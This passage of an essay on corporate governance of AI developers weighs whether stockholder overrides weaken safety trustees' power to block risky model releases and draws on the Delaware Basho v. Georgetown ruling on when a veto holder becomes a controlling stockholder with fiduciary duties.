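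The most serious objection is that stockholders would want to override the trustees when they block something very profitable, and the most profitable model may also be the most dangerous. Fried and Reiter rely on stockholders to recognise a real danger, but before a release the danger is usually only a probability. Suppose trustees block ten releases, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. Together, the releases would have had about a 65% chance of causing at least one disaster. Stockholders would see ten delayed products and a great deal of lost revenue, but not any disaster the trustees had prevented, so they could honestly conclude that the trustees were unreasonable.

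Deterrence has the same weakness, because trustees who fear an override will avoid decisions they cannot justify to stockholders, including refusals based on an uncertain but serious risk. A mission body exists largely to make such refusals. Fear of government action may restrain stockholders, as the paper suggests, but a government willing to intervene over a single model would reduce the need for a mission body.

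The paper also predates Anthropic's listing. If an override now depends on the founders' votes, the trustees have less to fear from outside investors and more from the founders, some of whom run the company.

Self-appointed trustees need some outside check, so drafters could keep the override but limit its use in a dispute over safety. For example, the override could take effect only a year after the vote, with the old trustees' refusals remaining in force until then. Stockholders could still replace a bad trust, but they could not use the override to rush out a particular model. A court could remove trustees sooner for dishonesty or neglect. Investors would lose money whenever the trustees were wrong during that year, but that cost would be known and limited.

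### When using a veto brings liability

Courts provide one check on veto holders. If a judge finds that a stockholder controls a company, the stockholder owes fiduciary duties to the company and its other investors. According to Delaware Business Court Insider's *VC Firms Should Be Mindful of Potential Controller Status* (2018), a stockholder is a controller if it owns more than half of the stock, or if it owns less but actually controls the company or the decision in dispute. A Delaware case from that year shows how a veto can help create such control.

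Basho Technologies was a young database company that regularly ran short of money. In June 2012 it sold preferred stock that carried a veto over any new stock ranking equal to or above it. Georgetown, an investment fund controlled by Chester Davenport, bought most of it. The veto had the broad wording that Benchmark's lacked, and applied whether Basho acted "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". Davenport saw that the veto made Georgetown the company's only source of money, and he told colleagues that he wanted to use this to take control and force a quick sale.

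In September 2012 Basho's chief executive, Don Rippert, got a $10 million offer from another investment firm, Updata. The deal would have removed some of Georgetown's blocking rights, and Davenport refused consent. Georgetown instead offered a loan if Basho hired the investment bank Davenport preferred. When a Japanese customer also offered to invest, Davenport emailed his team that they had "outflanked" Rippert months earlier. By early 2013 Basho was close to running out of money and accepted new financing from Georgetown on terms that gave the fund full control.

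Georgetown's plan failed. Other investors saw its conduct as a warning and stayed away, no buyer appeared, and Basho went into liquidation in 2016 with its stock worthless. In *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*, Laster (2018) held that Georgetown and Davenport had effectively controlled the company during the financing, so they had to prove that its terms were entirely fair, and they could not. He awarded about $17.5 million for the financing and $2.8 million for self-interested conduct afterwards, plus interest. *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Minority Shareholder Liable as Controlling Shareholder* (Mundiya, Seidel and colleagues, 2018) puts the total at $20.3 million. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019).

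A veto holder does not become liable just by refusing consent. Georgetown blocked the alternatives, helped push Basho into a crisis and then sold it a way out on terms that benefited Georgetown. That is quite different from a trust refusing to let a company release a dangerous model and gaining nothing from the refusal. Laster further reassured controllers in a 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, writing that a controlling stockholder may decline to vote for a change but owes a limited duty not to harm the company when it uses its votes to impose one. Refusing consent is much closer to declining to vote for a change than to imposing one.

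A mission body should still take the risk seriously, because it may already be a controller. The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of OpenAI Group's directors, so a plaintiff could show control without the complicated evidence used in Basho. Fried and Reiter agree that the Foundation may owe fiduciary duties when it blocks something, but they expect those duties to restrain it very little. OpenAI Group's charter puts the mission ahead of profit on safety and security, and the law lets the Foundation give profit a low priority on other subjects.

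The Foundation's vetoes over finance carry more risk than its committee's veto over safety. Suppose OpenAI Group urgently needs to sell new voting stock, and the Foundation refuses until the company gives it a larger stake at a low price. Even if the money went to good causes, the Foundation would be using its veto to profit from the company's distress, as Georgetown did. A demand for six more months of safety testing would be much easier to defend. A dated record of the trustees' reasons would also make a refusal much easier to defend, since Davenport's own emails were among the strongest evidence against him.
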